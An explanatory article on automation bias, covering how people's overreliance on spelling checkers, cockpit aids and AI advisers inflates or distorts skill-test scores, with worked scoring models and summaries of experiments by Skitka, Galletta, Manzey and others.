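# Overreliance on automated recommendations and how it distorts measures of human skill

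## What automation bias is and what a skill test measures

Automation bias is the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own checking, even when evidence against that output is available. A "tool" here is any automated system that flags errors or recommends answers, from a spelling checker to a chatbot. Psychologists began studying the tendency in airline cockpits in the 1990s, and later researchers found it in prescribing, pathology and everyday work with AI. When people take a skill test with a tool switched on, the result combines the tool's work with their own. The more readily they accept the tool's output, the less the result reflects what they can do alone.

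An applicant is writing a cover letter with a grammar checker running. She types "between you and I", the checker suggests "between you and me", and she accepts the change, though she could not explain why it is right. She may half know the rule and have typed in haste. She may never have heard of the rule and have accepted because the checker is usually right. Or she may have believed "I" was correct and deferred to the checker. The finished letter is the same in each case and contains no mistakes, so an employer who treats it as a sample of her English cannot tell which explanation is true.

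Now suppose the checker is wrong, and suggests "he met my brother and I" where the applicant had correctly written "me". An applicant who knows the rule will probably reject the change. One who doesn't know it may well accept, and so may one who knows it but defers to the checker. We can learn more about an applicant from her response to a wrong suggestion than from her response to a right one, which is why so much of the research on this subject uses tools that researchers have deliberately set up to make mistakes.

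### The idea's origin in aviation

The classic definition of automation bias comes from a study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. It uses the term for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to go by what the computer displays instead of cross-checking the instruments.

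Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on follow-up experiments with students, defines two forms of these errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. A commission error is doing something wrong because the tool recommended it, whether the person skipped the available checks or went ahead despite seeing contrary signs. In one experiment, students watched gauges while an automated aid announced when a gauge had entered its red zone. A student made an omission error by doing nothing when a gauge went red without an announcement, and a commission error by pressing a button in response to an announced red zone that the gauge did not show. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid could be wrong.

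Pilots make commission errors too. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

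Complacency, a related idea, means reduced monitoring of a tool. People showing it detect fewer malfunctions with automation running than they would under manual control. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Complacency overlaps heavily with automation bias, since a person who has stopped watching will also miss what the tool misses. But automation bias can occur without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks such as reading a computer-interpreted heart trace, so giving people one task in a quiet exam room does not prevent it.

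### Not looking, and looking but giving way

Jovchevski and colleagues base their account on a distinction between two states of mind that can lead to the same commission error. In weak automation bias, a person follows the tool without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person attends to that evidence but still follows the tool. The weak form looks like negligence, while in the strong form the person defers to the tool, giving its output more authority than their own assessment.

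Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Their example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue with and without an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved 29 of these estimates, but in the other 38 the expert replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one.

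An unsure expert who knows that the AI has a strong record may be right to defer to it, rather than biased, and the pathology experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when reliance matches what the tool can do, so the user's self-confidence does not settle whether deferring is justified. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then defers to an AI that labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data underrepresent people with irregular gig-economy incomes, like this applicant, so being unsure does not justify deferring.

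The loan officer is a convincing case because the officer knew of a specific flaw. The pathologists are harder to judge. Anyone who defers to a tool with a better record will sometimes trade a right answer for a wrong one, so 38 bad changes do not prove excessive trust on their own. It also matters that there were 29 good changes, and whether the experts had any means of telling the two apart. A trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, gives better support for the strong form, because many players acted against a firm view they had already formed. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant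 effect.

The two forms fit two explanations that psychologists have offered, that people save effort and that they trust tools too much. These can both be true. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer.

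Both forms of automation bias require contrary evidence that the person could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise proper to the role could, with effort, recognise it as contradictory. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Similarly, if the applicant does not know the rule about "I" and "me" and has nowhere to look it up, she is not biased when she accepts a bad correction, because she could not have recognised it as wrong. Not knowing the rule would not excuse a professional copy-editor, whose role requires knowing it. So a tester who watches someone accept a wrong suggestion cannot yet tell whether that person failed to check it or lacked the skill to see the mistake, and needs a separate measure of what the person can do unaided.

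### Reliance and overreliance

Following a tool can still be sensible. Reliance is how far a person's final answers depend on the tool's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Overreliance is following the tool when one's own judgement, or an available check, would have done better. Someone who places seven commas in ten correctly, and has a checker that gets nineteen in twenty right, should accept most of its suggestions. She overrelies only when she accepts a mistake she could have caught.

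People can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and attributed disuse mostly to false alarms. A test-taker who stubbornly rejects good corrections loses marks, as does one who accepts bad ones.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling, because people also rely on tools to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of the tool's quality. Researchers therefore can't replace observing what people accept with a questionnaire about trust. Under the common definition the paper reports, a person overrelies when they adopt a wrong output. This is easy to score because researchers only need to know which outputs were wrong. If taken literally,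 however, the standard is harsh, because it counts every incorrect comma a writer accepts from a tool, including those she had no way of catching.

Agreement can also be misleading. If the applicant would have written "me" without help, her final text matches the checker's advice even though she did not rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that simple acceptance counts do not distinguish this kind of agreement from reliance, and that some researchers instead record how often people change an initial answer to the one the tool recommends.

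### What makes a test score valid

In testing, the construct is the skill or trait that testers want to measure. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. A score on a grammar test, for example, can support one claim about a person but not another.

Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, named two main threats to a test's validity. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or it may be too broad, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. He called the second fault construct-irrelevant variance. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when difficult English in a science paper lowers the marks of pupils who know the science. It can also make a test too easy for some. His example is a reading-comprehension passage that a few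 candidates already know well, so their scores are "invalidly high" as measures of reading.

A checker that offers right answers during a grammar test produces the second effect, irrelevant variance, because people differ in how they use it. Suppose two candidates have the same unaided ability. One accepts every suggestion, and the other accepts only those she can justify to herself. If the checker is good, the first will earn the higher assisted score, even though the two are equally good at grammar. On an item where the checker is wrong, the second has the advantage. If the tool added the same number of marks to everyone, the scores would all be too high but the ranking would not change. A longer test does not help, because someone who habitually accepts suggestions will also accept them on the added items. The assisted score can therefore be highly consistent and still misleading.

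In Skitka's study, students monitored gauges with or without an automated aid that was right on 88 of 100 events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. Skitka remarks that people performed almost exactly at the automation's own level of reliability. The match is partly a coincidence, since the assisted students got about 83 of the 88 events on which the aid was right and between five and six of the twelve on which it failed. The assisted group scored higher overall but missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce, so using total scores to measure vigilance would rank the groups in the wrong order.

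Whether help from a tool counts as irrelevant depends on what the score is meant to show. Messick called the question "tricky and contentious", and noted that skill in communicating mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of broader mathematical competence. Similarly, an employer whose staff always have a grammar checker open may reasonably want to know how well an applicant writes with one, and an assisted score suits that purpose. It would be a mistake to read the same score as evidence that the applicant knows grammar.

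### Performance during practice and lasting learning

In a 2015 review of research on learning, the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguished performance, which a teacher can observe during practice, from learning, the relatively lasting change that supports later recall and use in new situations. Performance is an unreliable guide to learning because people may learn little from practice that goes smoothly and sometimes learn more when they make many errors.

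A tool that supplies corrections makes practice go smoothly. A student who writes ten essays with a checker may hand in cleaner text each time, either because she has learned the rules from the corrections or because she has become faster at accepting them. Her essays can't show which, but a withdrawal test can, at least in part. The tester takes the tool away and, preferably after some delay, sees how she writes without it.

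The same test can reveal that people have lost a skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after AI support was introduced. Results collected with AI assistance over those months would not have revealed this decline.

### Study designs and the questions they answer

Researchers have tried to separate skill from reliance in several ways.

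| Design | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong-advice items | Plant errors or silences in a spelling checker, a cockpit aid or an AI adviser | How often do people follow a tool when it is wrong? |
| Own-answer-first design | Collect an answer, show the advice, then collect a final answer | Did the advice change the answer, and for better or worse? |
| Withdrawal test | Remove the tool after people have practised or worked with it | What can people do alone afterwards? |
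| Field records | Examine results from colleges, programming contests and clinics | Do similar patterns appear outside the laboratory? |
| Checks of understanding | Ask people to explain or reuse what they accepted | Do they understand it? |
| Statistical models | Estimate skill and reliance as separate quantities | How much does each contribute to the answers? |

A tester who has only the assisted score lacks this extra information, and simple arithmetic shows that people with many different levels of skill could have earned the same score.

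## Why a score earned with a tool does not reveal ability

Suppose a tool recommends an answer to every item on a test. Call a candidate's unaided ability *s*, the share of items she would get right with no tool present. Call the tool's accuracy *a*, the share of items on which its recommendation is right. She follows the tool on a share *f* of the items, which means that on those items she gives its answer whatever her own would have been. Where she follows, she is right as often as the tool is, and elsewhere she is right as often as she would be alone. Her expected score is therefore

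assisted score = f·a + (1 − f)·s

Researchers who study decision aids use much the same equation. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) call their version the discrete-state deferment model. In this model, people who disagree with an aid defer to it at a fixed rate. The two equations give the same result because following the aid makes no difference when the person already agrees with it.

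A tester can find *a* by running the tool on the items before anyone takes the test, but that still leaves one equation with two unknowns. If the tool is right on 90% of items, every row below gives a score of 0.86.

| Share of items followed (f) | Unaided ability (s) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |

The candidates in the top and bottom rows got the same score. The first knows her grammar and ignored the tool, while the second accepted nearly everything it recommended and would get one item in ten right alone.

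### What the model assumes

The marker counts each answer as right or wrong. On each item, the candidate either adopts the tool's answer or answers exactly as she would have alone, so a suggestion never jogs her memory or confuses her. She follows the tool equally often whether or not she knows the item, and whether the tool is right or wrong, so she can't detect bad advice. Her habits stay the same throughout the test.

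People violate all of these assumptions to some degree. The least plausible is that someone follows the tool's recommendations as often when she knows the answer as when she is stuck. Most of the problems later in this section arise because this assumption fails.

A tester cannot infer *f* from how often a candidate agrees with the tool. Someone with an ability of 0.8 who follows the tool on a fifth of the items will give its answer on 84% of the items where it is right.

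### How the weaker candidate can score higher

In a hypothetical test, two candidates, Ruth and Tom, can use a tool that is right 90% of the time. Ruth would get 80% of the items right alone, and she follows the tool on 20% of the items. Tom would get 50% right alone, and he follows it on 90%. Ruth scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82, and Tom scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

| | Ability (s) | Share followed (f) | Score, tool 90% right | Score, tool 50% right |
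| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Tom | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

We can see why by rewriting the equation as s + f·(a − s). The tool changes a candidate's score by the share of its recommendations she follows multiplied by the difference between its accuracy and hers. The good tool adds 2 points to Ruth's score and 36 to Tom's. The bad tool lowers Ruth's score by 6 points and leaves Tom's unchanged, because it is exactly as accurate as he is. Tom overtakes Ruth when the tool's accuracy reaches about 84%. An employer who upgraded the checker from 80% to 90% accuracy would therefore switch from preferring Ruth to preferring Tom, even though neither one's ability had changed.

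Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people to judge whether images made of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. When they fitted the deferment model, people's estimated rates of deferring were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. If that model is right, Ruth and Tom are both quite ordinary. But a rival model, in which everyone leans towards the aid's answer and overrides it when their own impression is strong enough, fitted about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley tentatively prefer the rival because they find it hard to believe that people have no common tendency at all. Some of the spread in estimated rates may therefore come from the deferment model rather than from real differences between people.

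*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that assisted performance can mislead. In the study, 124 adults solved logic puzzles in three phases. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases, and in the middle phase some participants could give up a small number of points to get correct hints from a simulated AI. The researchers then used each person's performance in the middle phase to predict their performance in the last. On average, the predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute for those who had asked for hints, and too low by 0.15 for those who hadn't. These errors are modest compared with the three to four objects a minute that both groups averaged, and participants chose for themselves whether to ask for hints. But the errors are in the direction the model predicts.

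### Why differences between people shrink

Suppose Ruth and Tom both follow the tool on 90% of items. With the good tool, Ruth scores 0.89 and Tom 0.86. Their 30-point difference in ability becomes a 3-point difference in score because the tool supplies 90% of each person's answers. When two people follow the tool on the same fraction of items, *f*, the difference in their scores equals the difference in their abilities multiplied by 1 − *f*.

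Ruth is slightly ahead again. On a 100-item test, if chance affects each item separately, the difference between their scores has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and Tom would come out ahead about one time in four. A tester would need about 5,300 assisted items to separate them as clearly as 100 unaided items would, and even that would work only if their habits of accepting suggestions matched exactly. If Tom accepted every suggestion instead of nine in ten, he would score 0.90 and overtake Ruth.

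Candidates who use the tool more sensibly do not escape the problem. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, model people who turn to an AI only when they cannot do an item themselves. Anyone who is stuck can still pass at a rate that they call the item's AI floor, meaning the success rate of the best strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill under test, such as pasting in the question and sending back the reply. If the floor equals the tool's accuracy, the expected score becomes

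assisted score = a + (1 − a)·s

With the 90% tool, Ruth now scores 0.98 and Tom 0.95. The gap is 3 points again, but this time it is small because of the tool's accuracy rather than the candidates' habits. So a better tool makes the test less informative, even if nobody defers blindly.

Peh and colleagues calculate how many more items a tester needs to make up for the information lost. If a candidate has an even chance of doing an item alone, a floor of 0.5 cuts the information the item gives about her to a third, so a tester needs three such items to replace one without a floor. By the same formula, a floor of 0.9 would require nineteen. The loss is worse for weaker candidates, because those with no skill and those with a little will both pass at close to the tool's own rate.

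### What wrong-advice items add

A tester can recover some of the missing information by scoring the items on which the tool is right separately from those on which it is wrong. When the tool is right, a candidate succeeds either by following it or by answering correctly on her own:

score on right-advice items = f + (1 − f)·s

When the tool is wrong, she succeeds only if she goes her own way and is right:

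score on wrong-advice items = (1 − f)·s

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives *f*, and dividing the wrong-advice score by 1 − *f* gives *s*. This also assumes that the two sets of items are equally hard for the candidate. For Ruth and Tom, the method gives the exact values.

| | Right-advice score | Wrong-advice score | Difference (f) | Wrong-advice score ÷ (1 − f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
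| Ruth | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Tom | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A single answer can change Tom's estimated ability a lot, however, because he so rarely gives an answer of his own. Say the test has twenty items where the advice is right and twenty where it is wrong, and he gets nineteen of the first and one of the second correct. His estimated ability is 0.50. With one more wrong-advice item correct it would be 0.67, and with one fewer it would be zero.

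The method also gives the wrong answer if a candidate can recognize bad advice. Suppose a candidate with an ability of 0.8 follows 60% of the right suggestions and only 20% of the wrong ones. The subtraction estimates the rate at which she follows suggestions as 0.28, which matches neither of her actual rates, and the division puts her ability at 0.89 instead of 0.8.

Memory researchers have used this kind of arithmetic since 1991, when the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced his process dissociation procedure. As Balota (2026) explains in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, Jacoby wanted to separate deliberate recollection from an automatic feeling of familiarity. He compared a condition in which both would lead to the same response with one in which they conflicted, used the difference to estimate recollection, and then solved for familiarity. Critics have mostly attacked his assumption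 that the two processes are independent. Curran and Hintzman found that the estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated. Jacoby and Shrout replied that such correlations appear when researchers average across items or people, and the dispute continued. A tester who uses this method must make a similar assumption, which is harder to justify because people have an obvious reason to follow a tool more often when they are stuck.

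### Two people with identical results

Helen and Frank are two more hypothetical candidates. Helen knows every answer, so her unaided ability is 1.0, but on 40% of items she accepts the tool's suggestion without thinking. Frank knows 60% of the answers. He uses the tool only when he doesn't know the answer, and then always accepts its suggestion. We assume he never guesses correctly, so he would score exactly 0.6 without the tool.

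On right-advice items, Helen and Frank both score 1.0. Helen's own answers and the tool's are equally correct, and Frank uses the tool's answer when he doesn't know his own. On wrong-advice items, both score 0.6, because Helen accepts the tool's answer without thinking on 40% of the items and Frank doesn't know the answer to 40%. Subtracting and dividing gives f = 0.4 and s = 1.0 for both, which is correct for Helen and 40 points too high for Frank. Adding items or changing the mix of right and wrong advice will not help, because Helen and Frank have the same expected score on every item of either kind.

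The subtraction is right about both candidates, since each follows the tool on 40% of items. The division fails because it treats the items on which a candidate went her own way as a fair sample of all the items. That holds for Helen, but Frank went his own way on exactly the items he knew. Lucky guesses would reduce the difference between them without removing it. On a test with four options per item, Frank could expect to score 0.7 alone, still well below Helen.

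The same doubt applies to anyone's results, including Ruth's and Tom's. A candidate's ability cannot be lower than her wrong-advice score, because she earned those marks against the tool's advice. If she follows more readily when she is unsure, as most people presumably do, it also cannot be higher than the figure the division gives. These limits put Ruth's ability between 0.64 and 0.80, which is still useful to know, but Tom's between 0.05 and 0.50, which is too wide a range to be much use.

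Data from Skitka's gauge-watching experiment show an error of this kind. The averages for students with the automated aid imply that they followed it on roughly half the events and had an unaided ability of about 0.89, but the students who worked without the aid averaged 0.84. The two groups were made up of different students, and using averages can distort the calculation. Still, one would expect an overestimate if people relied on the aid most for the events they would otherwise have missed.

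Psychologists have faced the same problem in other research. *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* (Gutkin and Heck, 2025) discusses a task in which people glimpse a face and then say whether an object is a gun or a tool. According to one model, people first try to identify the object, and a racial association decides the response only if they fail. According to the other, the association comes first and deliberate control sometimes overrides it. Both models predict exactly the same frequencies of responses, so researchers cannot choose between them by counting responses, however many they collect. Gutkin and Heck add response times, because the models make different predictions about which responses will be fast. A tester could also time Helen and Frank, though a quick acceptance might come from someone who isn't thinking or from someone who sees at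 once that he doesn't know.

Without the tool, Helen would score 1.0 and Frank 0.6, so an unaided test would directly measure the difference in their ability. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) likewise argue in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that experiments with AI advice need to measure how people perform without it. A tester can switch the tool off for part of the test or collect a first answer before showing the advice, then fit a statistical model that estimates skill and reliance together.

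### When following is the best policy

Frank may know less than Helen, but he uses the tool better. To get the highest expected score, a person should follow the tool on every item where it is more likely to be right than she is. If she cannot tell which items those are, she has to go by overall accuracy. Following the tool on an item then changes her expected score on that item by a − s, the tool's accuracy minus her own, so she should follow it on every item if it is better than she is and on none if it is worse. Bartlett and McCarley call this the "best decides" rule. With the 90% tool, it would raise Ruth's score from 0.82 to 0.90. Everyone else whose ability was below 0.90 would also score 0.90, so the tester would learn only that none of them was better than the tool.

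A candidate who can tell which answers she knows can do better by doing as Frank does, and Ruth would then score 0.98. But checking takes time. Casolin and colleagues describe a proposal by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a candidate who spends a minute checking each of twenty suggestions can expect to find one mistake. On a timed test, she could probably earn more marks by spending those twenty minutes elsewhere.

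This makes it awkward to use the common definition of overreliance, which counts every accepted mistake. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. People who do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone seem to be relying on it too little, yet they lose most of their marks by accepting its mistakes. The researchers instead measure how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own, and compare that rate with an ideally rational person's rate given the same information. By this standard, if Tom has no idea which items he knows, he relies too little on a 90% accurate tool when he follows it on nine items in ten.

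Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that consistently outperformed them. Whichever kind of explanation came with the AI's answers, participants would have done better by always accepting them. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also consulting the participants' judgements. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that the researchers had chosen to be about as accurate as they were. Their performance suffered a little because they followed the AI somewhat too often, and far more because they followed it on the wrong questions.

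People do not reliably adopt the best policy, so a tester cannot work out *f* by assuming that they will. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, participants classified about 84% of the images correctly alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have reached 93% by always copying it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that performance fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had the most to gain from following the aid.

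Planting wrong advice in a test also changes how often a candidate should accept the tool's suggestions. If half of them are wrong, a candidate who has learned from an accurate checker to accept most suggestions will lose marks for a habit that serves her well at work. She may notice the mistakes and grow wary, and the tester will then record her accepting a smaller share of suggestions than she normally does.

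## Experiments with spelling checkers and cockpit aids

Researchers don't always need to plant wrong advice, because ordinary software makes mistakes. In 2005 Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues published an experiment that used the mistakes of Microsoft Word 2003. They asked 65 students to edit a business letter. Word's spelling and grammar checker, which underlines suspect words, was on for 37 students and off for the other 28.

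With the students' permission, the researchers also took test scores from university records as an outside measure of verbal skill. They used the SAT college admission test for the 33 undergraduates and the GMAT business school test for the 32 graduate students. They split the students at the median into 33 with stronger verbal skills and 32 with weaker ones.

The letter contained five errors that Word flagged correctly, five false alarms in which it flagged correct text, and five errors that it missed. An editor could make a commission error by acting on a false alarm, or an omission error by overlooking a mistake that Word missed. CNN's *Study*, a 2003 news item, quotes a sentence from the letter with one false alarm and one missed error: "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word treated the surname as a plural and suggested "have", but did not flag "rolls", which should have been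 "roles". The news item's error counts cover only 33 undergraduates, about half the number in the published results.

Galletta and colleagues scored each letter by counting the errors of each kind that remained after editing.

| Kind of item | Checker off | Checker on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors Word flagged | Weaker students left many more than stronger students | Both groups left fewer, and the weaker students drew level |
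| False alarms | The groups were about level | Both groups did much worse |
| Errors Word missed | Stronger students left far fewer than weaker students | Stronger students left about twice as many as with the checker off, and lost their lead |

The researchers had expected the checker's mistakes to hurt mainly the weaker students, who would not know when to overrule it, and had planned to warn such users. They were right about the flagged errors, where the weaker students gained most. But stronger verbal ability did not detectably protect students from false alarms, and the stronger students lost most on the errors the checker missed.

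That last result is odd if both groups trusted the checker equally. Suppose that without the checker, stronger students would find 75% of the errors it misses and weaker students 50%. If everyone assumed an unmarked passage was correct a third of the time, the two groups would find 50% and 33%, and the stronger students would still be ahead. For both groups to find 50%, the stronger students would have to make that assumption a third of the time and the weaker students never. Perhaps good editors relax more when a checker is running because they are more vigilant to begin with. But the experiment had only about sixteen students in each combination of ability and checker condition, and five items of each kind, so a modest remaining lead could easily have gone undetected.

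### What an examiner would have seen

The two groups differed in their admission scores and in their editing when the checker was off. But an examiner who saw only the letters edited with the checker on would have found that the groups did about equally well on all three kinds of item.

She would also have misread individual mistakes. "Bales have proven himself" looks like a weak grasp of subject-verb agreement, but the verb was correct in the original letter and the student changed it on Word's suggestion. An uncorrected "rolls" looks like ignorance of the difference between "rolls" and "roles", but some of the students who left such errors in would have caught them without the checker. The letters overstated weaker students' skill on errors the checker flagged and understated stronger students' skill on errors it missed.

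The total score would also have been misleading because it depended on the mix of items. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind, so Word was wrong on ten of the fifteen. A letter with mostly flagged errors would have made the checker look very helpful, and one with mostly missed errors would have made it look useless or harmful. Word 2003 was admittedly poor at checking grammar. When Kies tried it on the twenty most common grammar errors, it found six, and its suggestions were wrong for two of those.

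### Newer spelling software

Spelling checkers have improved a good deal since the early versions. In 1996, MacArthur and colleagues found that children with learning disabilities corrected only 37% of their spelling errors with a checker, compared with 9% using a dictionary. O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia*, tested Word 2013 on 18 students with dyslexia and 18 without. Each student wrote two short essays, one with the checker and one without. The students with dyslexia made more spelling mistakes without the checker, but both groups left almost no misspelled words when they used it.

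A better checker therefore hides differences in spelling ability more completely. Whether that is a fault depends on the exam. In a spelling test, the checker would remove nearly everything the examiner wanted to measure, but in a history exam it can remove a source of irrelevant variance. Many British universities ban spelling checkers in exams and instead ask markers to ignore the spelling of students with dyslexia. O'Rourke and colleagues point out that markers find this hard, since studies have repeatedly shown that misspellings lower the marks people give for other qualities of an essay. In their experiment, using a checker did not change the overall quality of the essays, and they conclude that it is suitable for exams.

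Errors like "rolls" were harder to remove, because a checker that only looks words up in a dictionary cannot find them. *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* (2017) reports an experiment with 64 college students in which a checker reduced spelling errors but not homophone errors, where a word is confused with another that sounds the same. Poor spellers gained more from the checker than good spellers when correcting a prepared story, and more of them said they put less effort into spelling when they had it. So weaker writers may be the ones who try less hard with a checker, which is the opposite of what Galletta's missed errors suggest. But the two studies used different measures, self-reported effort and errors left in a letter, and neither settles the question.

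Galletta's error rates come from Word 2003 and should not be applied to modern grammar tools, many of which use the surrounding sentence as context and would probably flag "rolls". The pattern itself may still hold with newer software, because researchers had already found it with a quite different kind of tool.

### Monitoring a simulated flight

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of the students also had an automated aid. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

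According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while the students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it about 65% of the time. The 3% figure makes the unaided students look slightly better than they were, because the researchers counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing an event. But they applied the same rule to both groups, so the comparison is fair.

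Wrong directives affected some students far more than others. Skitka reports that 23% followed all six and one student followed none, though all had the same training and instruments.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to follow more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. This fits the idea that people rely on a tool as much to share the work as because they trust its accuracy. Yet the students seem to have gained little from sharing the work, since those with the aid tracked the target no better than the others and rated the session just as difficult.

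In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested whether a reminder or a colleague would reduce overreliance. The team had 144 students work alone or in pairs and varied what it told them about the aid.

- Students whom the researchers told that they *could* check the aid's directives followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average.
- Students whom the researchers told that they *must* check followed 3.31, too small a change to count as a reliable improvement.
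- Students who also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors followed 2.59.

Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors. This makes sense if people use announcements as their cue to look, because an aid that misses an event doesn't announce it.

These were students on a simplified simulator, but professional pilots have behaved similarly. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so the questionnaire by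 itself would not have revealed their overreliance on the alert.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, designed a task that showed whether students who followed a wrong directive had checked the readings first. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it and order the right repair. The readings stayed hidden until students clicked on them, which let the computer log what each student had checked.

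In the first experiment, 42 of 56 students worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault, and the other 14 worked without one. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid gave eighteen correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, and students using it ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with 91% for the students working alone. The aid then misdiagnosed the next fault, and 18 of the 42 aided students ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 got the same fault right.

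Seven of those eighteen students had skipped some of the readings they needed, while the other eleven had opened every one. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than usual, whereas those who missed it moved on at their normal pace, apparently without noticing anything wrong.

Manzey and colleagues examined this more closely in a second experiment, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not checked all the necessary readings. The other five had, but only one of them could report the contradiction. The remaining four could not recall the readings correctly, and three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower.

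Faulty memory could explain this, since the students answered after committing themselves. But only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. Manzey and colleagues call the effect "looking-but-not-seeing". It falls between the weak and strong forms of automation bias, because the person consults the contrary evidence but never weighs it against the tool's advice. It also limits what a tester can learn from a record of clicks, in which these four students appear to be careful checkers.

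### How one mistake changes people's habits

The second experiment also tested whether people grow careless as an aid keeps being right, and whether they recover when it fails. Half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of their session. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final mistake | No earlier mistake: students who followed the wrong advice | One earlier mistake: students who followed the wrong advice |
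| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

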